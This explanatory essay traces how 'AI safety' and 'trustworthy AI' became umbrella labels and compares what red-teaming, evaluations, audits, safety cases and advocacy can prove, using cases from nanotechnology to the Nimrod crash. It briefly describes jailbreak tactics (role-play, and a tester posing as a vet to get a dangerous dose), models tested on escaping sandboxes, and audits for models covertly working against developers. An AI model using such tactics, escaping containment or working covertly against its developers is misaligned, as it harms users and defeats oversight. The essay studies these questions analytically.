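# AI safety and trustworthy AI as umbrella terms: how the labels absorbed red-teaming, evaluations, audits and advocacy

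## What an umbrella term is, and how practices differ in what they can prove

"AI safety" and "trustworthy AI" are broad names for work on the risks of artificial intelligence. People use "AI safety" mostly for efforts to stop AI systems from causing harm, and "trustworthy AI" for efforts to build systems that others can reasonably rely on. Companies, researchers and governments apply these names to activities as different as attacking a chatbot with trick questions, checking a firm's records and lobbying for a law. Soldiers, accountants and engineers practised several of these activities long before anyone tried them on AI. Scholars of science policy call names like these umbrella terms, meaning broad labels that link varied research or practices to a public concern and help them win money and authority.

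A shared label makes it easy to mistake one kind of evidence for another. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) is Amazon's account of how it tested one of its AI models before release. Amazon ran automated benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule) and had experts red-team the model, searching for failures as an adversary would. Two outside organisations, which Amazon calls "independent auditors", then reviewed the results. Nemesys Insights covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) covered the automation of AI research. According to Amazon, the reviewers agreed that the model "is safe for public release".

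Each activity supports a different claim. The benchmark scores show how well the model answers Amazon's questions about dangerous subjects. Red-teamers can show that a safeguard fails by getting past it, but if they don't succeed, they have shown only that they did not get past it in the time they had. The outside reviewers examined test results, scoring rubrics and the safety judges' notes to verify Amazon's findings. Such a review supports the claim that Amazon scored its tests properly, but it is weak evidence about any danger Amazon did not test for.

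"Safe" also has a narrower meaning here than a casual reader would suppose. Amazon measured the model against thresholds in its own framework, and its verdict covers the model only with trained refusals, content filters and continuous monitoring in place. Six months earlier, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) had stated the criterion more explicitly in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, which declared another Amazon model safe for release "as per our commitments" at that year's Paris summit. Amazon had written the criterion as well as announcing the result. Either verdict may still be right, but a reader who hears only "red-teamed, evaluated and audited" cannot tell what Amazon has established.

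### How a name becomes an umbrella term

In *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* (2013), Arie Rip and Jan-Peter Voß, who study the relations between science and government, describe how such labels come about. They start with a change in government research funding. Since the 1970s, funders have increasingly wanted "strategic" research, meaning basic research they expect to help with a practical problem later. Scientists who seek this funding have to persuade officials as well as other scientists.

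Researchers make what Rip and Voß call a "sales proposal". They look at what is on the political agenda, promise that their field will contribute to it, and adjust the proposal's content, and certainly its vocabulary, to fit. Officials need something to fund and justify their budgets by pointing to public problems, so they look for fields of research that they can connect to those problems. Businesses, campaigning organisations and social movements search in much the same way.

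A name that works for both researchers and policymakers brings them together. "Biogerontology" means little to a minister, but "ageing research" has room for specialists from many disciplines and fits with "the ageing society", which is already a political problem with a budget. Rip and Voß call the moment when the supply of research and the demand for it become linked under one such name a clinching event. They add that nobody can be sure of recognising one at the time, because only later developments show which announcement or conference mattered. Not every field has a clinching event. Sustainability researchers have competed for years under the names "global change research", "earth system science" and "sustainability science", and when funders and scientific councils launched a joint programme at the Rio summit of 2012, its title ("Future Earth – research for global sustainability") combined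 pieces of the rival names.

Funding programmes, research centres, journals and degree courses then form around the label. More people join, and they argue over what is central to the field, what is marginal and what falls outside it. Whoever settles the definition gains influence over funding. Eventually the label becomes routine, and outsiders no longer notice the arguments that shaped it. By then, a researcher can't abandon it without losing something.

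An umbrella label at first gives researchers some freedom, because funders accept a general promise and leave them to follow their own interests. Later the funders ask what they have received for their money, and officials can cite the same promise as a reason to tell researchers what to work on.

The promise attached to a label can survive the failure of projects carried out under it. Rip and Voß cite Kornelia Konrad's research on the "information superhighway", a slogan that Al Gore and others promoted in the early 1990s. Government agencies and cities invested in projects under that name, and when the projects failed, they blamed particular circumstances and invested in more. A label's success is therefore poor evidence that the people working under it can do what they promise.

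### The case of nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at a scale that is usually between 1 and 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Norio Taniguchi coined the word in 1974, and Eric Drexler popularised it through his book *Engines of Creation* (1986) and his Foresight Institute. Wullweber (2008) points out in *Nanotechnology* that Drexler used the word specifically for tiny machines that build other tiny machines and further products, atom by atom.

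Most scientists who worked at the nanometre scale didn't need the label "nanotechnology" and were happy to do materials science or supramolecular chemistry. Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer received a Nobel Prize in 1986 for the scanning tunnelling microscope, which researchers later used to move single atoms. Neither the press release nor their acceptance speech mentioned nanotechnology, and people listed the prize among the field's highlights only afterwards.

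The change began inside the American government. In 1997 Mihail Roco, who advised the National Science Foundation on nanotechnology, brought several agencies together for a meeting. An interagency working group met through 1998 and produced a common vision. In June 1999 the chemist Richard Smalley told a congressional committee that somebody bold should "put a flag in the ground" for nanotechnology. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in early 2000, which in hindsight was the decisive event. Rip and Voß describe a "funding race" in which other governments compared their spending and argued that they must not lag behind.

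Research institutes were putting nanotechnology into their names before the initiative began, and the practice grew with it. Publishers had launched 18 nanotechnology journals by 1998 and 165 by 2010, of which 142 were still being published. These figures measure the label's appeal better than they measure new science, since a publisher can start a nanotechnology journal for work that chemists were already doing.

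Once the word "nanotechnology" could bring in money, it mattered who was entitled to use it. Drexler's molecular machines did not suit the new mainstream, whose members began calling them science fiction. Smalley, who had once been inspired by Drexler's vision and had attended his meetings, became a prominent critic, and in 2003 the two debated whether such machines were feasible. Drexler answered that the mainstream was doing "superficial" nanotechnology and that his was the "deep" kind, but he lost the struggle over the word.

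The scientists who stayed within nanotechnology were funded fairly indiscriminately for some years, until politicians began to ask for results. In the Netherlands, a publicly funded consortium called NanoNed, which ran from 2003 to 2010, presented its themes as basic research with some possible applications. Its successor had to frame a large part of its programme around energy, water, health and food, and politicians also pressed it to spend 15% of its budget on research into risks. Major innovations were slow to arrive. Industry's products included coatings, dirt-repellent textiles and reinforced tennis racquets, which were useful but fell far short of the third industrial revolution that advocates had announced.

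Rip and Voß base their account on two cases, and they acknowledge having received research money in both fields. The idea of a clinching event is also hard to test, because an event counts as clinching only if the label later succeeds. Their account is best used as a guide to what to look for in a label's history. It is also an account of money and authority. The National Nanotechnology Initiative changed what many scientists called their work without changing what they could prove with an image from a scanning tunnelling microscope.

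### Boundary objects, empty signifiers and concept creep

Three other ideas cover parts of the story that the umbrella term leaves out.

A boundary object is a thing or an idea that different communities use for their own purposes while still recognising it as the same thing. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, developed the concept from the early history of a zoological museum at Berkeley. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to study how environment affects evolution. He depended on amateur collectors, a wealthy patron, university administrators and hired hands, none of whom needed to share his theory to take an interest in the birds and mammals of California. The concept explains how people cooperate without agreeing, which the market in promises and funding does not explain.

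Star and Griesemer attribute the museum's success both to the shared objects that kept participants together and to Grinnell's strict rules for collecting, preserving and describing specimens. Collectors who disagreed about what a specimen was for still had to record it in the same way, which made their contributions usable as evidence.

An empty signifier is a word that has lost its particular meaning and now stands for a general good that groups with conflicting demands can unite behind. Nobody can fix its meaning permanently, so the groups compete to define it. The idea comes from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, and Wullweber used it to explain why experts could not agree on a definition of nanotechnology. He argued that advocates needed a word vague enough to join clean water, new jobs, faster chips and national competitiveness in a single story. Some experts attributed the disagreement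 to scientists who borrowed the word for grant applications, and others to the technology's many uses. Wullweber did not think either explanation was wrong, but he thought both left out the political reason.

The concept adds this explanation of how vagueness can be politically useful, which scholars have since tried applying to "trustworthy AI". Wullweber goes too far, though, when he writes that only the word held the different nanotechnology projects together, because buildings, budgets and careers do so too. Rip and Voß, who refer to his work approvingly, found institutes and journals that they expected to outlast the fashion.

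Concept creep is the gradual widening of a concept of harm, horizontally to new kinds of harm and vertically to milder ones. *Concept Creep* (Haslam, 2016) introduced the term for changes in psychology, and *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) gives bullying as an example. In the 1970s, psychologists used "bullying" for intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker child. They later extended it horizontally to adults at work, shunning and online abuse, and vertically to single or unintended acts.

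Concept creep explains how a term's meaning can drift over decades, perhaps without a funder, rival groups or a strategy. Not all concepts drift this way. Haslam and colleagues report a study of about 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2018 in which some of the concepts had broadened. But a separate analysis of official criteria for mental disorders between 1980 and 2013 found no general loosening, although the criteria for some disorders, including autism, had become more inclusive. Anyone who claims that a concept has crept therefore needs evidence about that particular concept, and this applies to the dispute over whether "AI safety" has crept.

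It is also not obvious that creep does damage. Critics complain that people stop understanding one another when a word covers too much. Kitsik (2025), in *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, replies that speakers can be more specific, for example by saying "street harassment" or "workplace harassment" when "harassment" is too broad. She counts "safety" among the inflated terms and argues that inflation matters because of its effect on attention, since the problems a community files under a powerful word get more of its money and time. Her reply to the critics is sound when speakers take the trouble to be specific, but a company that announces a "safe" model has little reason to do so.

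### Five practices

Five practices make up most of the work discussed here. The first is red-teaming, a deliberate search for failures by people or programs acting as an adversary. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes testers misleading a model, asking it to play a role or repeating the same request. Testers may also attack the systems around a model. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sealed computer systems in which it trains them.

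An evaluation is a planned test that measures what a model can do or tends to do, such as how skilled it is at hacking or how often it lies. An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria that ends in a reported finding. Auditors may add a statement of assurance, which gives their degree of confidence in their conclusion. The two terms overlap in use. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also counts assessments of a company's safety protocols as evaluations. The voluntary accord that the leaders of six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 appears to accept either practice, since it commits them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

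A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Whoever writes one may draw on evaluations, red-teaming and audits, but must also explain why those results together justify the conclusion. Policy advocacy is an organised attempt to persuade governments or the public to adopt a rule or priority. Advocates may use findings from any of the other practices, but they are seeking a decision, which a legislator may reasonably make on evidence that would not satisfy an engineer.

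### Four questions about proof

These practices differ in what claim they support, what criterion they apply, how much evidence is enough, who must produce that evidence, and who judges it.

The third question is the standard of proof, meaning how much evidence, and what kind, a practice requires before people accept a claim. Even many tests may not be enough if they measure the wrong thing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to be sure results mean much outside the settings where researchers obtained them.

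The fourth concerns the burden of proof. Whoever bears it must produce the evidence, and loses the argument if the evidence is missing. If a developer bears the burden, it may not release a model until it has shown that the model is acceptably safe. If its critics bear it, the developer may go ahead until somebody demonstrates a danger. Judging the evidence is a separate job from producing it, though one company often does both. Developers still do much of the testing in-house, as Kumari notes, and a committee of the board of OpenAI's own foundation oversees the company's safety decisions. OpenAI has also brought in outsiders, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The firms have different tasks, so they will not provide four opinions on one question. Apollo, for example, is to look for models that covertly work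 against their developers, while Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own tests.

An invented example shows how much two practices can differ in what they prove. A pharmacy chain wants a chatbot for its website, and the supplier says the chatbot is safe, meaning it will not recommend dangerous doses. The supplier's testers first run an evaluation. They give the chatbot 1,000 questions drawn at random from the chain's past enquiries, and pharmacists mark the answers and find that four are dangerous.

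This supports the claim that the chatbot goes wrong on about 0.4% of questions like these. The chain's criterion is fewer than one dangerous answer in a hundred. Whether the chatbot meets it depends on the standard of proof, because four errors in 1,000 are compatible, at the customary 95% confidence level, with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.1% to about 1.02%. The chatbot passes if the chain requires only the measured rate to be below 1%, but narrowly fails if the whole range must be.

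Three pharmacists then red-team the chatbot for two days. On the second afternoon, one of them poses as a vet, moves the conversation from a horse to a child, and obtains a dangerous dose. The claim is now that a user can defeat the safeguard, judged against a rule that no user should be able to. One transcript is enough to show a breach. It doesn't show what percentage of ordinary conversations would end this way, because the pharmacist was looking for a failure and ordinary customers are not. If the three had found nothing, the supplier could say only that these people had failed to break the chatbot in two days.

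The practices also differ in how much the chain has to take on trust. To rely on the evaluation, the chain must believe that the testers drew the questions fairly and that the pharmacists marked the answers honestly, which is a good reason to have someone outside the supplier check. The transcript requires less trust because the chain's own staff can try the same conversation. A red-team report that lists no failures is the hardest to judge because it gives staff nothing to repeat. The chain has to ask how skilled the attackers were, what access they had and who paid them.

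## Red teams, audits, tests and safety cases before AI took them up (to about 2015)

### Red teams in war games and computer security

Soldiers have long had some of their own side play the enemy, but the name "red team" is more recent. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024), in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, trace the term to military scenario testing, which the US government made a formal practice during the Cold War, and find that it reached computer security only later. In 2003 the Defense Science Board, a committee of Pentagon advisers, reviewed the Pentagon's red teams. Its report, *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, describes a red team as a group that an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans and assumptions by playing the adversary, arguing as devil's advocate or giving independent advice. The board's chairman called the Pentagon's record with red teams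 "mixed at best".

One of the better red teams dated from the early 1970s, when the US Navy began a programme to look for ways the Soviet Union might threaten American ballistic-missile submarines. Its members worked from what physics and engineering allowed, and judged weaknesses by the needs of nuclear strategy. During the 1970s and 1980s the submarines had to be able to survive for hours, which was enough to deter a nuclear exchange. After the Cold War planners thought in days or months, so a weakness that had hardly mattered could become serious. The board attributed the programme's long life partly to the team's access to details of the submarines, and partly to its reporting to a senior official outside the submarine programme who could order corrections.

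A red team can prove a weakness by demonstrating it once. In the early 1990s the American missile defence organisation began asking small groups of young officers and civil servants to solve problems such as how an enemy might defeat a planned defence. They had recent engineering degrees but no classified information about the system, and often built their devices with commercial software and standard machine tools. Several of these devices worked in flight tests, which was good evidence that an unsophisticated enemy could build them too, but the board could not tell whether the work had much effect on the missile defence programme. Red teams gave advice, and the board wrote in a draft memorandum for the defence secretary that they "are not an oversight function".

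A red team that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, as the Japanese navy's rehearsal for the battle of Midway shows. In May 1942 its officers spent four days gaming the operation. Rear Admiral Ugaki, who presided, set aside the umpires' rulings when they went against the Japanese side. When somebody asked how the carrier force would respond to enemy carriers on its flank, the reply was so vague that there was probably no plan. Nobody made one afterwards, and American carriers appeared on that flank during the battle. The board had a similar complaint about Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American exercise whose organisers promised the opposing force some freedom to fight as it chose but controlled events so that it could not.

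The board also described red teams that tried to work out what their sponsor wanted to hear, assumed the enemy thought as they did, or lacked the resources to mount a serious challenge. These teams would tend to report few weaknesses, but so would a good team testing a strong system.

Computer security specialists met the same difficulty. In *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974), Paul Karger and Roger Schell of the US Air Force reported that they had broken into Multics, an operating system designed with unusual attention to security. They concluded that the Air Force could not rely on it to keep secrets from users without clearance, but could use it where everyone was already cleared to see secret material. The break-in showed that an attacker could defeat the system's controls, but whether the system was secure enough still depended on who would be using it.

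Red-teaming later became the name for a wider kind of attack. *The Cyber Operations Readiness Triad (CORT)* (2001), a paper annexed to an earlier Defense Science Board report, listed red-teaming separately from vulnerability assessments and vulnerability evaluations. As security specialists came to use the term, a red team has an objective, such as copying a particular file, and may pursue it by any route its sponsor permits. It might deceive a receptionist or exploit a forgotten server, so it tests the organisation's whole defence, including whether anyone notices the attack. In the 1997 Eligible Receiver exercise, a National Security Agency team got into Pentagon networks with publicly available hacking tools.

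Counting failed attacks doesn't help much in judging how secure a system is. Attackers choose the attempts they think most promising, so the attempts are not a random sample, and nobody can calculate from twenty failures the probability that the twenty-first attempt will fail. Companies that red-team language models have the same problem.

### Financial audits and what they assure

Most red teams report in confidence to whoever commissioned them, but a financial auditor writes mainly for outsiders, such as shareholders and lenders, who must decide whether to trust a company's accounts. The directors prepare the accounts, and the auditor checks them against published accounting rules and gives an opinion on whether they are fair "in all material respects".

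An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Auditors often start from a rule of thumb such as 5% of profit before tax. For a company with a pre-tax profit of £10 million, they might design their work to detect errors that add up to £500,000 or more, so a clean opinion would give very little assurance that £20,000 isn't missing.

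Auditors give one of two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and lets the auditor state that the accounts are fair. Limited assurance requires less work, mostly asking questions and checking whether the figures look plausible. The auditor then says only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest the accounts are wrong. Readers may mistake the second statement for the first.

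The amount of checking expected of auditors has changed, usually after a scandal. In the 1890s the manager of the Kingston Cotton Mill in England overstated its stocks of cotton and yarn for several years, and the auditors accepted his certificates. The Court of Appeal decided in 1896 that they had done their duty, and one judge called an auditor "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound". In 1938 investigators discovered that about $19 million of the $87 million in assets reported by McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, did not exist. Much of it was imaginary stock in warehouses the auditors had never visited, because customary practice didn't require them to. The following year the American accountants' institute made it normal procedure for auditors to attend stock-takes and to ask a company's customers to confirm what they owed.

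Auditors' independence has been harder to secure because the companies they audit pay them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and creating a public board to inspect auditors.

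### Michael Power and the audit as ritual

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, thought this kind of checking had spread too far. In *The Audit Society* (1997) he described an "audit explosion" in Britain from the 1980s onwards, as governments extended auditing to hospitals, universities and much else. An auditor can count a company's cash but has no comparable way of measuring good teaching or good medicine. According to Power, auditors therefore examined the organisation's own system of controls, and organisations responded by producing records that auditors could examine. The audit could then become a ritual that reassured people without revealing much about the quality of the work. When an audit missed a problem, the usual response was to demand more auditing.

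Evidence given after the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, which killed 31 people in west London, supports him. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, the judge Charles Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls the testimony of Major Holden, a former railway inspector. Holden told the inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" when they should have been checking what happened on the ground, and that they seldom asked whether the railway company's safety plan was adequate.

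Power's criticism does not apply to every audit. American auditors made at least one kind of fraud harder when they began attending stock-takes, which brought them closer to what mattered, the stock itself. His argument is most persuasive where people have not agreed on what a good result would look like, because auditors then have little to check except procedures.

### Paired tests for discrimination

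Social scientists use "audit" to mean something different. To find out whether landlords discriminate, researchers send two people to ask about the same flat. They match the pair in age, income and manner so that, as far as possible, the two differ only in race. If the landlord repeatedly offers flats to the white tester and tells the black tester that nothing is available, the researchers have evidence of discrimination without needing to see the landlord's files or ask permission.

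One pair proves little, because the landlord may have let the flat in the hour between the two visits. Researchers usually want to make a claim about an average, so they need many trials. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented CVs to employers who had advertised jobs in Boston and Chicago, and assigned the names at random. Employers called back 9.65% of the CVs with names common among white Americans and 6.45% of those with names common among black Americans. Because the names were assigned at random, better qualifications in one group can't explain the gap, but employers may have been reacting partly to the social class they associated with a name.

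Here outsiders must produce the evidence, and other researchers or a court may judge it. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held that a black tester could sue a landlord who had lied to her about available flats, even though she had never intended to rent one. Researchers who later audited algorithms drew on both this tradition and financial auditing.

### Test sets and the meaning of a clean record

Machine-learning researchers also judge a system by its average performance over many trials. A program that learns from examples may simply memorise them, so its developers hold some examples back and use them only for testing. They usually claim that the program's error rate on new examples will be about the same as on the held-back ones, provided the new examples come from the same source.

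Yann LeCun and his colleagues built MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, from two sets supplied by the American standards agency NIST. Census Bureau employees had written the digits meant for training, and high-school students had written those meant for testing. The employees' writing was much cleaner, so a program's score depended heavily on which group had written the test digits. LeCun and his colleagues therefore included both groups' digits in both the training set and the test set. This made comparisons between programs fairer, but it did not measure how well any of them would read envelopes for the Post Office.

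Repeated use also weakens a test set, because developers keep whatever changes happen to raise the score, and the best of many scores is likely to be partly luck. In 2015 the organisers of ImageNet, a competition in recognising objects in photographs, barred the Chinese company Baidu for a year. Its researchers had submitted results to the test server about 200 times in roughly six months, although the rules allowed only two a week.

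Suppose, however, that the testing is sound and the system never fails. The failure rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation gives a limit on how high it might be. Call the true failure rate p. The chance that a single trial goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

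(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and the upper limit is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the limit is about 1% (the exact figure is 0.99%). James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors' attention in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

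The result does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%. It means that if the rate were 1% or more, a clean run of 300 would happen less than 5% of the time. The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- The trials are independent. If the 300 trials are really 30 questions, each reworded ten times, and every rewording succeeds or fails together, then n is 30 and the limit is nearly 10%.
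- The testers draw the trials at random from real use. Easy trials make the limit too low, and a red team's attacks don't estimate the ordinary failure rate at all.
- The testers recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to about 2%.
- The system and its users stay the same after the test.
- The testers decide when to stop without regard to the results, and they report every trial. A developer who repeats the test until one run is clean has not earned the limit.

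The rule also shows that testing becomes impractical when failures must be very rare. Aviation engineers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To support that figure by testing alone, they would need three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years with one aircraft. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this point about software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Anyone claiming that such a system is safe needs other evidence, and an argument that connects it to the claim.

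### Safety cases and acceptable risk

British nuclear regulators were among the first to ask for such an argument. In 1957 a reactor at Windscale that made plutonium for weapons caught fire. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, the fire led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate. Nuclear plant operators needed a licence, and the standard licence conditions came to require them to produce and maintain an adequate safety case. Other industries followed, often after disasters. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 men.

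*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) contrasts safety cases with the older approach, in which a regulator set technical requirements and a company claimed to be safe because it had met them. With a safety case, the regulator sets a goal and the company has to show that it has reached it. This suits new technology, which may not have good rules yet, but the regulator has to understand the technology well enough to disagree with the company.

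Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, explains that British operators must reduce risks to a level "as low as is reasonably practicable" rather than to zero, which means that they may take cost into account and should spend more on larger risks. The Health and Safety Executive, which then regulated nuclear plants, put numbers on this in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, first published in 1988. It suggested that an annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, was intolerable, and that a risk below 1 in a million was broadly acceptable. Between these levels, operators had to keep making improvements until the cost became grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Engineers can estimate the risks, but setting the thresholds also requires a judgment about how much risk people should have to accept.

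The operator, who creates the risk and knows the plant best, bears the burden of proof. An independent regulator then challenges the case and can stop the activity if the case is seriously deficient. Wilkinson says that once the regulator has accepted the case, running the plant in any way other than the case describes is an offence. Inspectors still need to visit, since they sometimes find that an installation is better or worse than its safety case suggests.

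Wilkinson, who worked on offshore safety for the Australian government, believed that most of the benefit of a safety case came from preparing it. He described a 1970s oil platform that was later modified to receive another pipeline. While preparing its safety case, the operator realised that long stretches of pressure-relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million on changes. The example shows that a safety case can reveal a danger, but doesn't show how often this happens. Sujan and colleagues reviewed the use of safety cases in six British industries and concluded that more research was needed to establish whether they work and what they cost. Outsiders struggle to find out because companies usually keep their safety cases confidential.

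### The Nimrod review

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire-suppression system. A recent safety case had stated that the aircraft was safe.

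Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) after a two-year investigation. The Ministry of Defence had handed the safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers, who took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. None of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part in it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint presentation. About 40% of the risks it identified had not been properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed XV230.

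In a passage that Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces, Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the safety case had therefore become a paperwork exercise. He later listed "self-fulfilling prophesies" among the common faults of military safety cases, whose writers argued that equipment was safe when they should have asked what might make it unsafe.

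Relying on those 30 years of flying was also a misuse of a clean record, because the 3/n rule applies only while the system and its conditions stay the same. Engineers had modified the Nimrod, its parts were ageing, and the RAF was using it more heavily. The record wasn't entirely clean either, since the fleet had suffered fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s. Haddon-Cave (2013) says in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that people had come to regard these leaks as normal. Each leak that didn't catch fire looked like more evidence of safety, even though it meant that one of the two conditions for a fire was already present.

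According to the review, a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident. Nobody can test this directly, but it is plausible, because someone who looked could have found the fuel, the hot pipe and the missing fire protection.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", make them much shorter, and have the armed services write them with help from the people who operated the equipment. He also repeated advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety specialists at the University of York, that people writing safety cases should argue that "the risks are controlled" and not that "the system is safe". Others were harsher. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the Nimrod to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments for safety and do little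 to improve it.

Renaming the safety case would probably not be enough, because an operator who needs permission to continue would still have a reason to reach a favourable conclusion. Kelly pointed out that a safety case needs one person skilled at building the argument and another skilled at attacking it, and that the second is too often missing. AI developers who have since adopted safety cases will also need someone who can attack the argument.

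### Advocacy before the harm is proven

All these practices examine something that exists or that somebody plans to build and operate. Policy advocates, by contrast, often want a government to act against a harm that nobody has yet observed, because the harm may happen while they wait for proof.

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans because the gases were stable and not poisonous. In *Stratospheric Sink for Chlorofluoromethanes* (1974), the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability was a danger. The gases would last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Molina and Rowland had laboratory chemistry and calculations, but nobody had measured any ozone loss caused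 by CFCs.

Rowland began publicly calling for a ban on CFCs in spray cans. In 1975 DuPont, the largest manufacturer, took out newspaper advertisements promising to stop production if reputable evidence showed that the gases endangered health by depleting the ozone layer. The two sides disagreed about the chemistry and about who should bear the burden of proof. Rowland thought a credible mechanism and a serious, long-lasting harm were enough to justify restrictions, while DuPont wanted to keep producing CFCs until someone had demonstrated the harm.

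American legislators came closer to Rowland's position. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences supported the theory, though its estimates of the eventual ozone loss ranged from about 2% to 20%. In 1977 Congress allowed regulators to act against substances that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and endanger public health. The government banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut CFC production while scientists were still establishing what had caused the hole. In March 1988, after an international panel of scientists had tied the loss of ozone to CFCs, DuPont announced that it would phase them out.

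The advocates turned out to be right, but their success doesn't show that governments should accept every such argument. Spray cans were an easy place to start because manufacturers already had substitutes. In 1974, the year Molina and Rowland published their paper, Paul Berg and other biologists asked colleagues to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, for fear of creating dangerous microbes. The pause led to strict rules for laboratories. Those dangers did not appear, and within a few years the US government began to relax the rules. Neither group of scientists could have known in 1974 whether its fears would prove correct.

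## How the labels "AI safety" and "trustworthy AI" were made (2010–2021)

### From friendly machines to safety engineering

The people who first used the phrase "AI safety" were warning of a harm that nobody had observed. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener had already warned in 1960 that machines might come to dominate people as they grew more capable. In the 2000s, researchers who took this danger seriously usually called their subject "machine ethics" or "friendly AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), used "friendly AI" for a machine that was far more intelligent than people but still wanted what was good for them.

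Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, preferred the name "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering", or "AI Safety" for short. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) states that he coined it in 2010. (The second author is apparently a joke about Microsoft's spelling checker.) The paper acknowledges that somebody may have used the phrase informally before, and a footnote cites a 1995 journal article on whether "safe AI" was possible. Yampolskiy claims only that he was the first to use "AI safety" in a peer-reviewed publication and that he made it popular. His own paper is weak evidence that he made it popular.

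"Friendly" describes a machine's goals, while "safety engineering" brings to mind the design of bridges and aircraft. Yampolskiy did want the field to borrow methods from software engineering and cybersecurity, but his criterion for safety was stricter than theirs. A company defending its network tries to reduce the number of successful attacks. Yampolskiy argued that a single failure of a superintelligent machine might cause a catastrophe from which nobody could recover, so AI safety had to mean no successful attacks at all. He also thought this was unachievable. Testing could never show that a developer had met this criterion, because even a long record without failures is compatible with a small failure rate. British nuclear regulators, by contrast, had named a level of risk that they considered broadly acceptable.

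In the same paper he used the label much more loosely. His timeline of AI failures includes a false warning of nuclear attack in 1983 and a fatal self-driving car crash in 2016, but also a Go program that lost a game. He predicted that joke-writing software would sometimes fail to be funny. He also reported that failures were increasing exponentially, but this is doubtful because he picked the examples himself and the number of AI systems was growing too.

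### The Puerto Rico conference

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, brought AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico to meet economists, lawyers and philosophers. Thousands of people later signed an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The research topics attached to the letter ranged from the effect of automation on jobs to methods of proving that software meets its specification. Elon Musk promised $10 million, and by July the institute had chosen 37 projects to share about $7 million.

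The conference's official title was "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", but by October the institute had a web page about its "AI safety conference in Puerto Rico".

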